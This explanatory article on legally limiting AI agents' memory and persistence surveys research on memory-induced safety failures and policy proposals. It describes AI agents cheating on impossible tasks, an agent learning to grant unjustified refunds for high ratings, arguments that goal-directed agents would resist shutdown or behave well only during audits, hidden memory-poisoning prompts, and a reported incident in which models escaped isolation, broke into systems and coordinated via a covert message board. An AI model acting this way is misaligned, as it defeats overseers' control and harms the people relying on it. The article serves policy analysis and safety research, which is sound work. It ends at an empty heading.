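# Limiting memory and persistence in AI agents by law

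## What counts as an AI agent's memory, and what could a law limit?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps. It plans, runs tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results and picks the next action. Developers have mostly built agents to start each task without information from earlier ones, but a growing number now keep information between tasks, and some run on a schedule with no fixed end. Stored information can change what an agent does weeks later, which raises the question of whether the law could or should limit what agents keep, and for how long, as a safety measure. Such a law would have to define what it limits more precisely than the word "memory" does.

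On Monday, a programmer opens Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, to fix a failing test. The agent reads a few dozen files and tries two fixes that don't work. The programmer then explains that the tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program, and asks the agent to remember this. The next fix works, and the programmer closes the session. On Tuesday, a new session begins with a fresh context window, the text a model can read at one time. This window no longer contains Monday's conversation, the contents of the files or the reasoning behind the failed fixes. The remark about Redis is still available because the agent saved it in a small text file on Monday, and the software loads an index of such files at the start of each session. The software also loads any standing instructions the programmer has written by hand.

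The repaired code also remains overnight, as does a transcript of Monday's whole session on the programmer's disk. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period, 30 days by default according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. It keeps the agent's notes until the programmer or the agent edits or deletes them. The short note, which is the part that continues to shape the agent's work, can therefore outlast the full record.

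An agent's persistent memory is the information it stores outside the context window and can read again in later sessions. Cross-session state is a wider category that covers anything one session leaves behind that can change the agent's behaviour in another, including files, credentials and unfinished tasks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) prefer the wider category in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works. Their examples show that a narrower one could miss things such as a saved credential, which few people would call a memory but which can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. A stateless agent starts every session with nothing carried over. Claude Code comes close when its notes and instructions are switched off, but code it wrote on Monday would still be there for Tuesday's session.

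### Where the information sits

The context window holds what the model is working with now. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, call this short-term memory and tie it to a single task. When a long session fills the window, many agents compress the older text into a summary. Before doing this, OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, takes an extra turn, without showing the user, to prompt the model to save anything important to a file. Material can therefore pass from the context window into persistent memory without the user asking for it or seeing it happen.

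Notes are the simplest form of persistent memory. OpenClaw keeps one file of facts about its user, one of lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day's observations. According to its documentation, "there is no hidden state" beyond what the agent saves to disk. Claude Code sorts its notes into four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing projects and deadlines, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. At the start of a session, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever limit comes first, and it opens the other files when it needs them. Both agents' notes are ordinary text that a person can open, correct or delete.

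A large collection of notes will not fit in the model's context window, so agents also use searchable stores. The software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages whose embeddings are close to the question's. OpenClaw combines this with a plain keyword search, which is better at finding exact terms such as ID codes. The index amounts to a second copy of the notes, in a form people cannot read directly.

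Summaries of past sessions, unlike notes, can contain sentences that nobody wrote or asked the agent to save. In 2024, ChatGPT started keeping a list of individual saved memories, which it mostly wrote when the user gave a strong cue. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in 2025 and rebuilt in June 2026, that reads across many conversations and composes an up-to-date picture of the user. OpenClaw uses the same name for a scheduled job that scores recent notes and adds the high-scoring ones to long-term memory, excluding material from untrusted sources.

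Information can also be stored in a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts weights as memory only if they keep changing with experience after deployment, which excludes the weights of most released models because they stay fixed during use. Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own AI model, does update its weights after deployment. It collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current model, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and can ship a new version every five hours. No identifiable part of the updated weights corresponds to any one user's remark. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that it is much harder to set an expiry date for a single record, trace its origin or delete it in weights than in an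 external store. The paper also lists a model's saved internal computations as a place where information can be kept. Only that model can use them, and people can barely inspect them.

### One fact from writing to deletion

In law, a retention limit requires whoever holds stored information to delete it or make it unusable after a set time. A retention duty requires them to keep records for a minimum time. Erasure is the deletion of stored information on request or by order.

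Suppose that on 1 May a user tells ChatGPT about a work trip to Singapore in July, an example OpenAI uses. First, the trip is written to memory, either because the user asked ChatGPT to remember it or because the background process picked it up unasked. A rule could limit this step by requiring a request before anything enters memory, by barring some kinds of information altogether, or by setting only the default. Defaults already vary. Claude Code's notes are on by default in local sessions, and so is OpenClaw's consolidation job, but the newer ChatGPT memory system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* help page.

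The fact is then stored, often in more than one place. It is in the original chat, and may also be in a separate saved memory, an itinerary the user uploaded, or an airline's email if the user has connected a Gmail account. A retention limit could cover some or all of these, and it needs a starting date for each. Claude Code, for example, records when it wrote each of its structured notes. A rule could also require separated memory, which divides what an agent stores by user, task or purpose so that it cannot read one part while working on another. ChatGPT offers a version of this with its project-only setting, which stops chats inside a project from drawing on conversations outside it, and vice versa.

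Summarising can undermine a simple time limit. Once the trip is over, ChatGPT's background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Under a 90-day limit, the remark of 1 May would expire on 30 July. But if the process rewrites it on 21 July and the rewritten sentence counts as new information, that sentence lasts until 19 October, and another rewrite before then would extend it again. A legislator could close the gap by making every summary inherit the earliest date among its sources, but the software would then have to record those sources. Ding and colleagues find that summarising tends to lose this information.

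In September the user asks for a restaurant, and the software determines whether the trip is relevant. This step is retrieval, and a law could limit it without restricting what is stored, for instance by allowing the agent to use a fact only for the purpose the user shared it for. Retrieval can also send details outside the conversation, since ChatGPT may use what it has stored about a person to word a web search. Some existing controls limit retrieval but are easy to mistake for deletion. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT brings up a subject, but OpenAI says it leaves the original source in place.

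Retrieval is harder to handle when the stored fact is a permission. A note that the user approved a purchase may be accurate on Monday but dangerous to act on by Friday. OpenClaw advises users to store such notes with their conditions and expiry dates, but warns that the notes don't enforce anything; hard limits have to come from approval settings elsewhere in the software. A law could require a new approval at the time of the action, whatever the stored note contains.

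Deletion comes last and takes the most steps. The saved memory may remain after the user deletes the chat about Singapore, and the chat still mentions the trip if the user deletes only the saved memory. To remove the fact, the user has to go through the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but doesn't remove earlier conversations that used an email. After the user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* page gives a 30-day schedule for permanently deleting chats that the user has deleted, unless security or legal obligations require the company to keep them longer.

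An erasure rule would have to settle how many of these copies it covers, when they must be erased, and who is responsible for copies that have moved. OpenClaw can import notes that Claude Code has written and leaves the originals untouched, so two programs from different makers can each control a copy of the same fact. Researchers have also studied forgetting and rollback, which means reversing decisions that a bad record caused, less than writing and retrieval. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 dealt with retrieval, 200 with writing, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with rollback. These figures count papers rather than products, and the survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a census, but they suggest that a law on deletion would depend on the less-studied techniques.

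### Three meanings of persistence

So far, "persistence" has meant stored information. The word can also mean that an agent remains the same agent over time, or that a program keeps running. The three often occur together, but a law that limits one can leave the others unrestricted.

Ding and colleagues distinguish storage from running time. They count an agent as persistent if it wakes once a day and acts on what it stored the day before, but not if it runs around the clock and wipes everything between requests. OpenClaw both keeps notes and runs scheduled tasks for reminders, timed checks and recurring work. Deleting its notes would not cancel those tasks, and capping its running hours would leave the notes in place.

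Identity continuity, the degree to which an agent counts as the same one over time, is harder to define. It can rest on memory, persona, weights, a running process or an identifier, and in ordinary use one of these can change or move without the others. When OpenClaw imports Claude Code's notes, the information moves to a different agent. When Cursor ships new weights, the model changes but the product keeps its name. Ding and colleagues include persistent identity among their conditions for an always-on agent, but they require only that one can recover the same agent after an interruption and hold it accountable for what it did before. Tang and Saadé treat identity continuity as a question of attribution, because an agent may act across several services for a long time and investigators need to trace its actions and the authority behind them. An agent identifier, a lasting label that ties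 actions to an agent and to a responsible person or firm, would serve that purpose even for an agent that stores nothing between sessions.

### What the agent can read and what its overseers can read

An activity log is a record of what an agent did, which someone keeps so that people can inspect it. The agent need not be able to read it. ChatGPT's temporary chats show how far the two can separate: such a chat creates no memories, yet OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The next conversation cannot draw on the temporary chat through ChatGPT's memory, while the company can still consult its copy. (The separation runs in one direction only. A temporary chat can use existing memories if the user chooses the personalised version.)

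Companies already keep their own copies for different periods. Anthropic keeps individual subscribers' Claude Code data for five years if they let the company use it to improve models, and for 30 days if they don't. It keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, though some can arrange for no retention. For developers who connect to its models directly, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. None of these periods applies to the notes that Tuesday's session reads from the programmer's own machine.

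Information can also shape an agent's answers when people can see little of it. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped the reply. Model weights are the extreme case, because nobody can read from them what a particular user contributed.

A record kept as a log can also become memory later. Claude Code keeps local transcripts so that a programmer can resume an old session, and resuming one lets the agent read the old conversation again. Conversations that a company holds for five years to improve its models can affect the weights of a later model, even if no agent ever looks them up. A legal line between memory and logs would therefore have to depend on which programs can read a record, during what work, and whether anyone may train on it.

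## Do agents behave less safely as their memory grows?

In controlled tests, agents with persistent memory usually break safety rules more often than the same agents without it, and in several tests the rate rises as information accumulates. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary use. The results depend heavily on how the memory works, and in a few tests agents with memory did better than agents without it. A retention limit changes only how long information is stored, and the age of stored information may not be what makes it dangerous.

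*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handles emails and scheduling at a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's history of heart disease. Patient B, who also has diabetes, then asks about medication. The assistant retrieves Patient A's records and includes details from them in its reply. No single memory operation has failed, and nobody has attacked the system. The paper calls this temporal memory contamination, meaning unsafe behaviour that arises when an agent reuses ordinary stored information in the wrong setting.

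### Separating memory from everything else that changes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues looked for contamination by running agents with memory through a long series of real emails and counting their violations. The 1,867 messages came from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and ran from January 2000 to August 2001. The agents' violations increased over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory that read the same messages. The emails became more frequent and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse, so any agent would have had more chances to disclose something it shouldn't. The agents with memory committed more violations overall, but the timeline alone could not show how much of the rise came from their growing memory and how much from the changing mail.

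To separate the two, the researchers used the same 40 test questions, or probes, throughout and varied only the memory. They reset the agent, replayed the first part of a stream of messages and let the agent store what it normally would. They then ran the probes against a read-only snapshot of the memory, so that answering them added nothing to it. They repeated this with longer stretches of the stream, adding 200 messages each time.

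The same model also answered every probe with no memory at all. A second language model, acting as judge, marked each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a violation as memory-induced only if the judge marked the answer with memory unsafe and the answer without memory safe, and if they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. For a memory design *a* that has stored ℓ past interactions, the violation rate is:

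q_a(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation ÷ all probes

If 12 of the 40 probes produce such a violation after 2,000 messages, q_a(2,000) is 0.3.

Besides the Enron emails, the study used two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each. One was set in a medical practice and had 13 overlapping storylines. The other was set in a university registrar's office where many students had similar names or circumstances. Inventing the messages ensured that no model had seen them in training, which is a risk with the widely available Enron emails.

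### Which memory designs did worse

The researchers tested eight memory designs, and the rate typically rose as the store grew. It rose most steeply in designs that search the whole store for passages with a similar meaning, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5 on the two invented streams. It stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, in a design that holds only the most recent messages. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

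Shuffling the messages before the agent stored them did not remove the upward trend, but it substantially lowered the rate for one design that arranges memories in a tree. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the amount of stored content matters more than the order in which it arrived.

The agent also behaved less safely when it retrieved summaries. In one case, one email gave an employee's severance pay as £15,000 and another gave a colleague's as £25,000. The software condensed the two into a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

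The main results use probes that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot run, so, as the researchers warn, these rates do not measure how often deployed agents fail. A random sample of ordinary messages produced the same upward trend at lower rates.

The judge was also too strict. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and found 81 memory-induced violations. The judge had flagged all 81, but also 80 others. The true rates could therefore be around half of those reported, and lower still on the registrar stream, where fewer than a third of the flags were correct. The researchers treat their figures as an upper bound. They argue that the judge's mistakes do not depend on how much the agent has stored, and so cannot produce a false upward trend. This is plausible but not certain, because they infer it from the types of mistake and do not report an error rate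 for each memory size. Retrieved text also seems to affect the judge's accuracy, since it wrongly flagged about 17% of safe answers from agents with memory, against about 5% from agents without it.

A further experiment tested whether agents would reveal credentials. It used OpenClaw, the personal agent that keeps its notes in plain files, and a similar platform called SecLaw. The researchers planted unique fake credentials in the agents' working environment. An agent could read them as part of a job but was not supposed to reveal them. A program searched the agent's replies, the files it wrote and its tool records for the exact strings, so the experiment did not need a judge. The 20 probes were routine developer jobs, such as running a health check that the agent had earlier written itself a note about. Before each probe, the researchers filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens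 of harmless notes about unrelated work.

The reported violation rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of platform and model, which used Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Haiku had the steepest increase and Opus the smallest. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 0.10 (2 of the 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. No agent flagged its own actions as unsafe.

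The risky note was the same at every memory length, and only the harmless text around it changed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a growing volume of text weakens the effect of safety instructions, and that many routine mentions of configurations and services make access to credentials look normal. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also leaves open whether the same text would reduce safety as much if it built up within one long session. If it would, clearing memory between sessions would solve only part of the problem.

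### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Contamination involves true information that turns up in the wrong place, but an agent can also draw a bad rule from its own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended and harmful changes in an agent that improves itself. These changes can be in its weights, memory, tools or the way it organises its work.

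In one experiment on memory, researchers had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the strategies it found useful. They then asked it to write malicious code. The agent had refused 99.4% of such requests before the repairs, but refused only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context window. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's training had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, still well below the original level. The comparison was with an agent that had no added text, so some of the drop may come from having a lot of coding material in the context window, regardless of what the strategies recommended.

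A second experiment suggests that one bad experience can matter more than a large store of memories. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

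Similar shortcuts appeared in a set of 40 handwritten cases in which agents had a record of past actions and the feedback those actions earned. One medical agent, whose record showed good feedback for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, top models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business. Without the record, no model did so.

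More capable models do not reliably avoid the problem. In the experiments in *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. After a request for kindness, agents endorsed incorrect work. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, stronger versions of Claude's Sonnet and Opus models cheated more when they had memory. The tests mostly cover one family of models and fairly short tasks. In the OpenClaw experiment, by contrast, Opus deteriorated least, so greater capability may help with some memory failures and worsen others.

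### What MemEvoBench adds

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a standardized test for misevolution. It has 108 cases in which a user asks for advice on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 workflow cases in which the agent uses tools such as email. The agent starts each case with a memory store that mixes correct and misleading entries. The misleading entries tend to leave out a warning or turn one person's good experience into a general rule, and few are plainly false.

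Each case has three rounds of related requests, and the software adds the agent's answer to memory after each round. In one version, a simulated user gives biased feedback, praising risky shortcuts and criticising cautious answers that take more time or effort. Another language model then judges whether the agent failed to avoid the risk.

On average, about 76% of the nine models' first-round answers were unsafe in both kinds of task. Xie and colleagues report a clear increase in failures from round to round only when the feedback was biased. However, comparing rounds has the same weakness as the Enron timeline, because later rounds contain different requests. Qwen3-32B, for example, failed 78% of workflow cases in the first round and 89% in the third, even with no memory. Comparing results within the same round is more reliable. In the third round, biased feedback raised the average failure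 rate by about 10 percentage points on advice and 6 on workflows.

Results from the memory-free control were also mixed. Memory made a large difference on advice. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 67% of cases with the contaminated store and 27% without it. On workflows, the two models tested without memory failed about as often as they did with it, so their unsafe handling of tools evidently had other causes, which a limit on memory would not remove.

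The researchers tried two protections. One was a safety prompt that told the model to question what it retrieved. The other added a tool for correcting misleading memories, and web search for the advice tasks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in the third round, averaged across the nine models.

| Task | No protection | Safety prompt | Prompt and correction tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
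| Advice | 75 | 55 | 35 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 86 | 70 | 50 |
| Workflows | 84 | 83 | 76 |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 90 | 87 | 82 |

The safety prompt helped with advice but did almost nothing for workflows. The correction tool did better on both, but most models got worse at spotting misleading entries over the rounds. Web search may account for some of the improvement on advice.

The newest of the nine models, DeepSeek-V3.2, is about a year old. The older ones include GPT-4o from May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. The comparisons between conditions are more useful, but they also need repeating on newer models.

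### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Memory can make it worse, because an opinion the user mentioned weeks ago can influence the answer to a question that doesn't refer to it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 such cases. The median model failed 97.8% of them, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. Turning memory off reduced the failures substantially.

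The researchers also tested whether memories from one part of a person's life distorted answers about another. The median failure rate was 53%, and the models varied far more on this measure, from 4% to 91%. When the researchers swapped in memories from unrelated cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level, which suggests that the particular memories caused the failures.

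Both sets of cases are deliberately hard, because software searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. A model failed a case if even one of its three answers failed. The tests cover chat assistants rather than agents that use tools. They are better evidence that memory can cause these failures than of how often users encounter them.

The form of the memory also affects how sycophantic a model is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that read a user's earlier chats with models that read memories extracted from such chats. Across three memory systems and five models, the extracted memories produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the extraction step. This may be because extraction keeps the user's belief but drops the discussion around it. If so, a law that made companies delete old transcripts but let them keep extracted memories would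 leave in place the form that produces more sycophancy.

An agent therefore has to judge when a memory should guide its answer and when to ignore it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure this ability. Filtering memories before the model sees them is a crude substitute for this judgment. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely resembled the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and leakage between subjects fell from 50% to zero. But the models failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%, which is close to having no memory. Letting another language model choose the memories preserved more usefulness but barely changed sycophancy. In *MemRiskBench* (2026), a standard filter did worse than no filter, although the five models tested were very small.

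### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Microsoft explains, in an account of its own defences, that an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt when an agent has no memory, but memory lets the attacker plant something in one session that takes effect in another. By then the user has forgotten the original document or web page, and investigators have a harder time tracing the cause. *Hidden in Memory* studies a version in which an assistant stores a fabricated fact about its user, which can lie dormant and then resurface in several later conversations.

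Companies have already tried to plant requests in the memory of the public's AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some website buttons offering to summarise a page with an AI assistant also carried a hidden request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All of them came from real businesses seeking promotion, and free tools made the buttons easy to add.

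The report counts attempts but does not show how many changed an assistant's memory or influenced a user's decision. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly argues that research on poisoning and leaks does not establish how common these failures are in deployed systems, but does justify treating memory as a safety boundary and testing agents over many sessions.

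### When memory makes agents safer

Some evidence suggests that memory can make agents safer. Xie and colleagues repeated their tests with A-MEM, a more structured memory system that links related notes, using three models for the advice tasks and two for the workflows. On workflows, both models were safer with A-MEM than with no memory. Qwen3-32B failed 60% of first-round cases with A-MEM and 78% without memory, and the gap was still 17 percentage points in the third round. The agents may have benefited from the correct procedures in the memory store, which also contained misleading ones. Adding the correction tool then raised the failure rate in five of six comparisons, so it is hard to recommend as a general remedy.

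On advice tasks, an agent with a contaminated memory could fail less often than one with no memory if it also had the correction tool and web search. In the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 14% of cases with memory and both tools, compared with 21% without memory or tools. Because only the agent with memory could search the web, this is not evidence that memory itself helped, but it does show that an agent with memory need not be less safe than a stateless one.

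Developers also build memory into safety systems. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guard that screens requests to an agent using a store of safe and unsafe patterns. After each decision, a model adds, revises or deletes an entry, or leaves the store unchanged. A blanket retention limit would delete the patterns such a guard had stored from earlier attacks. But *LiSA* (2026), which also uses memory to improve safety filters, warns that retrieving a single wrong item can cause a privacy leak or let an unsafe action through.

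### What the results imply for a retention limit

None of these experiments tested a retention limit, so any conclusion about one is an inference. The most encouraging result is that the violation rate stayed flat in the design that kept only recent messages. However, that design holds a fixed number of messages, with no time limit, and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. A busy office might replace all of them in a day, while a quiet one might keep the same messages for months.

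A time limit could leave far more messages in memory than a small buffer does. Patients' storylines in the fictional medical practice last about a year, and the stream has about 4,000 messages. If they arrived evenly, a 90-day limit would keep roughly 1,000 of them in memory at any time. That might stop the violation rate from rising further, but there is no reason to expect the rate to be as low as with a small buffer. Even with the small buffer, the rate on the difficult probes was often 0.1 to 0.2.

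It is also unclear whether deletion kept the rate down. The recent-messages design also does not search by meaning or summarise, and the experiment changed all of these features together. The tree-shaped design also discards much of its original text. Al-Tawaha and colleagues score its rate of forgetting at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.7 they give the recent-messages design, yet its violations rose steeply on the invented streams. It merges old messages into summaries and searches those summaries by meaning, so information from different people can survive in combined form after the originals are gone. A retention limit that exempted summaries could have the same result.

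An expiry date would work best against outdated information. In one registrar case, the agent told a student that they still needed 29 credits, a figure from an audit a year earlier, which a six-month limit would have removed. The same limit would do little about two patients who write in the same week, a refund from which an agent learns a bad rule by the next day, or a planted instruction that takes effect a few days later. In the OpenClaw experiment, 20,000 tokens of harmless notes were enough to raise the violation rate, and a heavily used agent could write that much well within most plausible time limits.

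The evidence therefore supports limiting how much an agent can read during a task, and whose records it can read, more directly than it supports limiting how long records are kept. To test a retention limit properly, researchers would take one of the designs that search the whole memory store, delete entries and any summaries made from them after 30, 90 or 365 days, and run the same probes with each limit.

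## Should agents also face limits on their goals, identity and running time?

A retention limit controls what an agent stores. Some researchers worry more that continuity could let an agent keep a goal from one session to the next, hide its progress, and resist shutdown because a shutdown would end the project. If they are right, a law might do better to limit how persistently an agent pursues a goal, how long it runs, or how easily it can drop its identity. Most of these proposals have not been put into practice, and memory plays a smaller part in the dangers they address than one might expect.

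### How continuity could lead an agent to resist shutdown

Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. For example, a company might ask an agent to raise its sales over the coming year. The agent can't raise sales in October if somebody turns it off in March, so a plan that keeps it running scores better. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore call self-preservation an instrumental goal, one that helps to achieve nearly any other. It could emerge without anyone programming it and without malice on the agent's part. An agent too weak to prevent a shutdown would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was stronger.

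Bengio and colleagues divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the actions open to a system). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the worst dangers. To be goal-directed, it has to prefer one outcome to another, and it needs memory, in the form of a persistent state, to keep track of that preference and act on it. Without such a state, the sales agent would not know on Tuesday what it had been trying to do on Monday.

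But this state can exist without persistent memory, so clearing an agent's memory removes its record of progress but may leave the goal in place. The company could paste the sales target into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. Bengio and colleagues note that even a language model with no goals of its own acts in a goal-directed way if software restates a goal at each step. Training can also leave tendencies in the weights, which every session shares, and a single session can last long enough for the incentive to matter.

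*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) argues that an agent's record of past events still matters. Episodic memory is memory of events the agent took part in, as opposed to general facts. An agent can deny a single action without remembering anything, but to keep up a deception for weeks it has to track what it has done and what it has told people. Memory could also let an agent learn when safety audits happen and what they check, and then behave well only during audits.

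The evidence for this is thin. DeChant cites a simulation in which GPT-4, under pressure to commit an illegal act, deceived people about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. A scratchpad for working through one task is closer to thinking aloud than to long-term memory, so the result doesn't show that cross-session memory increases deception. The memory tests in the previous section mostly found misplaced facts and badly learned lessons, not plots across sessions.

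Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that the danger comes from planning. They start with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results. If an advanced system aims to maximise a reward that people may withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove human control when it gets the chance. They extend the argument to any agent that plans over long periods far better than humans can. Because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, they want the law to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and to control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting.

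This ban would cover an excellent long-term planner with no persistent memory, but not a simple assistant that remembers everything. It would also apply mainly when a developer builds the system, which is a problem if the system keeps learning afterwards. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which favours rules based on how autonomously an agent operates, points out that continual learning blurs the line between training and use. An agent that was a mediocre planner at release might improve in use, and in that case limiting its memory or weight updates could support the ban.

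### A system with no memory between questions

Bengio and colleagues would rather build systems that are not agents. Their "Scientist AI" is a research plan for a system with two parts. One part generates theories that could explain a set of observations. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right, averaging over the competing theories. A doctor could ask whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the system would return a probability and take no further action.

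It would also keep nothing between queries, so the same question with the same context would get the same result, however many questions came before. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could undo this by feeding the system's answers and fresh observations back into the next query, which would make it start to work as an agent. They also consider a hidden agent inside the system that works out its situation from clues in the questions. To guard against that, they suggest not mentioning the AI in the query, or asking about an imaginary world in which the AI's answers have no effect.

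Scientist AI relies on more than forgetting. Its training would not reward it for changing the world, and it could only return a probability. If a law removed memory from today's agents, they would still have their tools and any tendencies produced by their training. The design therefore supports developing an alternative to agents more than it supports making existing agents forget.

### Notes left in the surroundings

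A stateless agent can write something down where a later session, or another agent, will find it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI, communication between them often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as external memory, and others noticed it and saw that they could use the same place to collaborate. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, which happened to wipe the messages, but agents had a new message board by 8 July.

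The agents had used storage that OpenAI provided for something else as memory. A law that covered only the stores a developer labels as memory would miss this, which is another reason to define the law's scope by cross-session state. But these models were hunting for security flaws under reduced safeguards, so we can't infer from the incident how often an ordinary assistant would do the same.

DeChant answers the case against memory differently, arguing that people can inspect what an agent writes down. Nobody can watch everything a capable agent does, so its overseers will need records of its actions. An agent's history is also unusually easy to withhold from it. It can look up most public facts online, but it can learn what it did last Thursday only if someone gives it the record.

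To keep these advantages, DeChant proposes four principles:

- People can interpret the agent's memories.
- Users can add and delete memories.
- Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit its memories.

Claude Code's text notes do well on the first three principles but fail the last, because the agent can revise the notes. DeChant includes that principle because an agent whose reward depends on its own account of its work might find it easier to improve the account than the work. The software that deletes expired notes under a retention limit should therefore run outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent would also decide what its overseers can see.

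Readable notes are only useful if somebody reads and understands them. An internal OpenAI team saw some of the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Even so, the ability to inspect notes is a strong argument against banning memory outright. If an agent is going to keep notes for a long task, its overseers are better off when the notes are in a file they know about.

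### Capping goal persistence

OpenAI names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. A retention limit would not have set a point at which they had to stop.

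In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring and capping goal persistence, which they define as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles and changing strategy when the first approach fails. An agent can do this within ten minutes and without persistent memory. They would also measure how rigidly an agent sticks to its preferences across tasks and how far it proceeds without asking a human.

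An agent might hide its persistence during a test, so Boddy and Joseph want to look inside the model. Researchers would run it through scenarios that involve persistence and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the trait from the model's internal numbers. Another probe would supply a direction in which to push those numbers. At selected layers of the model, the software would then make this change:

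h → h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at that layer, v is the direction associated with persistence, and α sets how far to shift h along v. A controller would adjust α until the first probe's reading matched a chosen target between −1 and 1. If an agent had failed five times to repair a program, a target near 1 would make it look for a sixth approach, which might mean working around an access restriction, while a target near −1 would make it report the failure and stop.

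If the dial worked, regulators could require tests before release and set lower limits for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. The law could also set an absolute ceiling, as emission standards do for pollution. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the dial works. They adapt a method that other researchers used to control a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and wealth, and it isn't clear that models represent goal persistence as simply.

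The right ceiling may also differ between agents. Boddy and Joseph say that agents in critical infrastructure might need high persistence for reliability, together with low independence and flexible preferences. A single ceiling for every agent would rule out that combination. A cruder behavioural test could start sooner, because it requires no breakthrough in reading a model's internal state. The test would give an agent an impossible task and check whether it reports failure or starts probing systems it should not touch, though some agents might recognise the test.

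### A fixed number of steps

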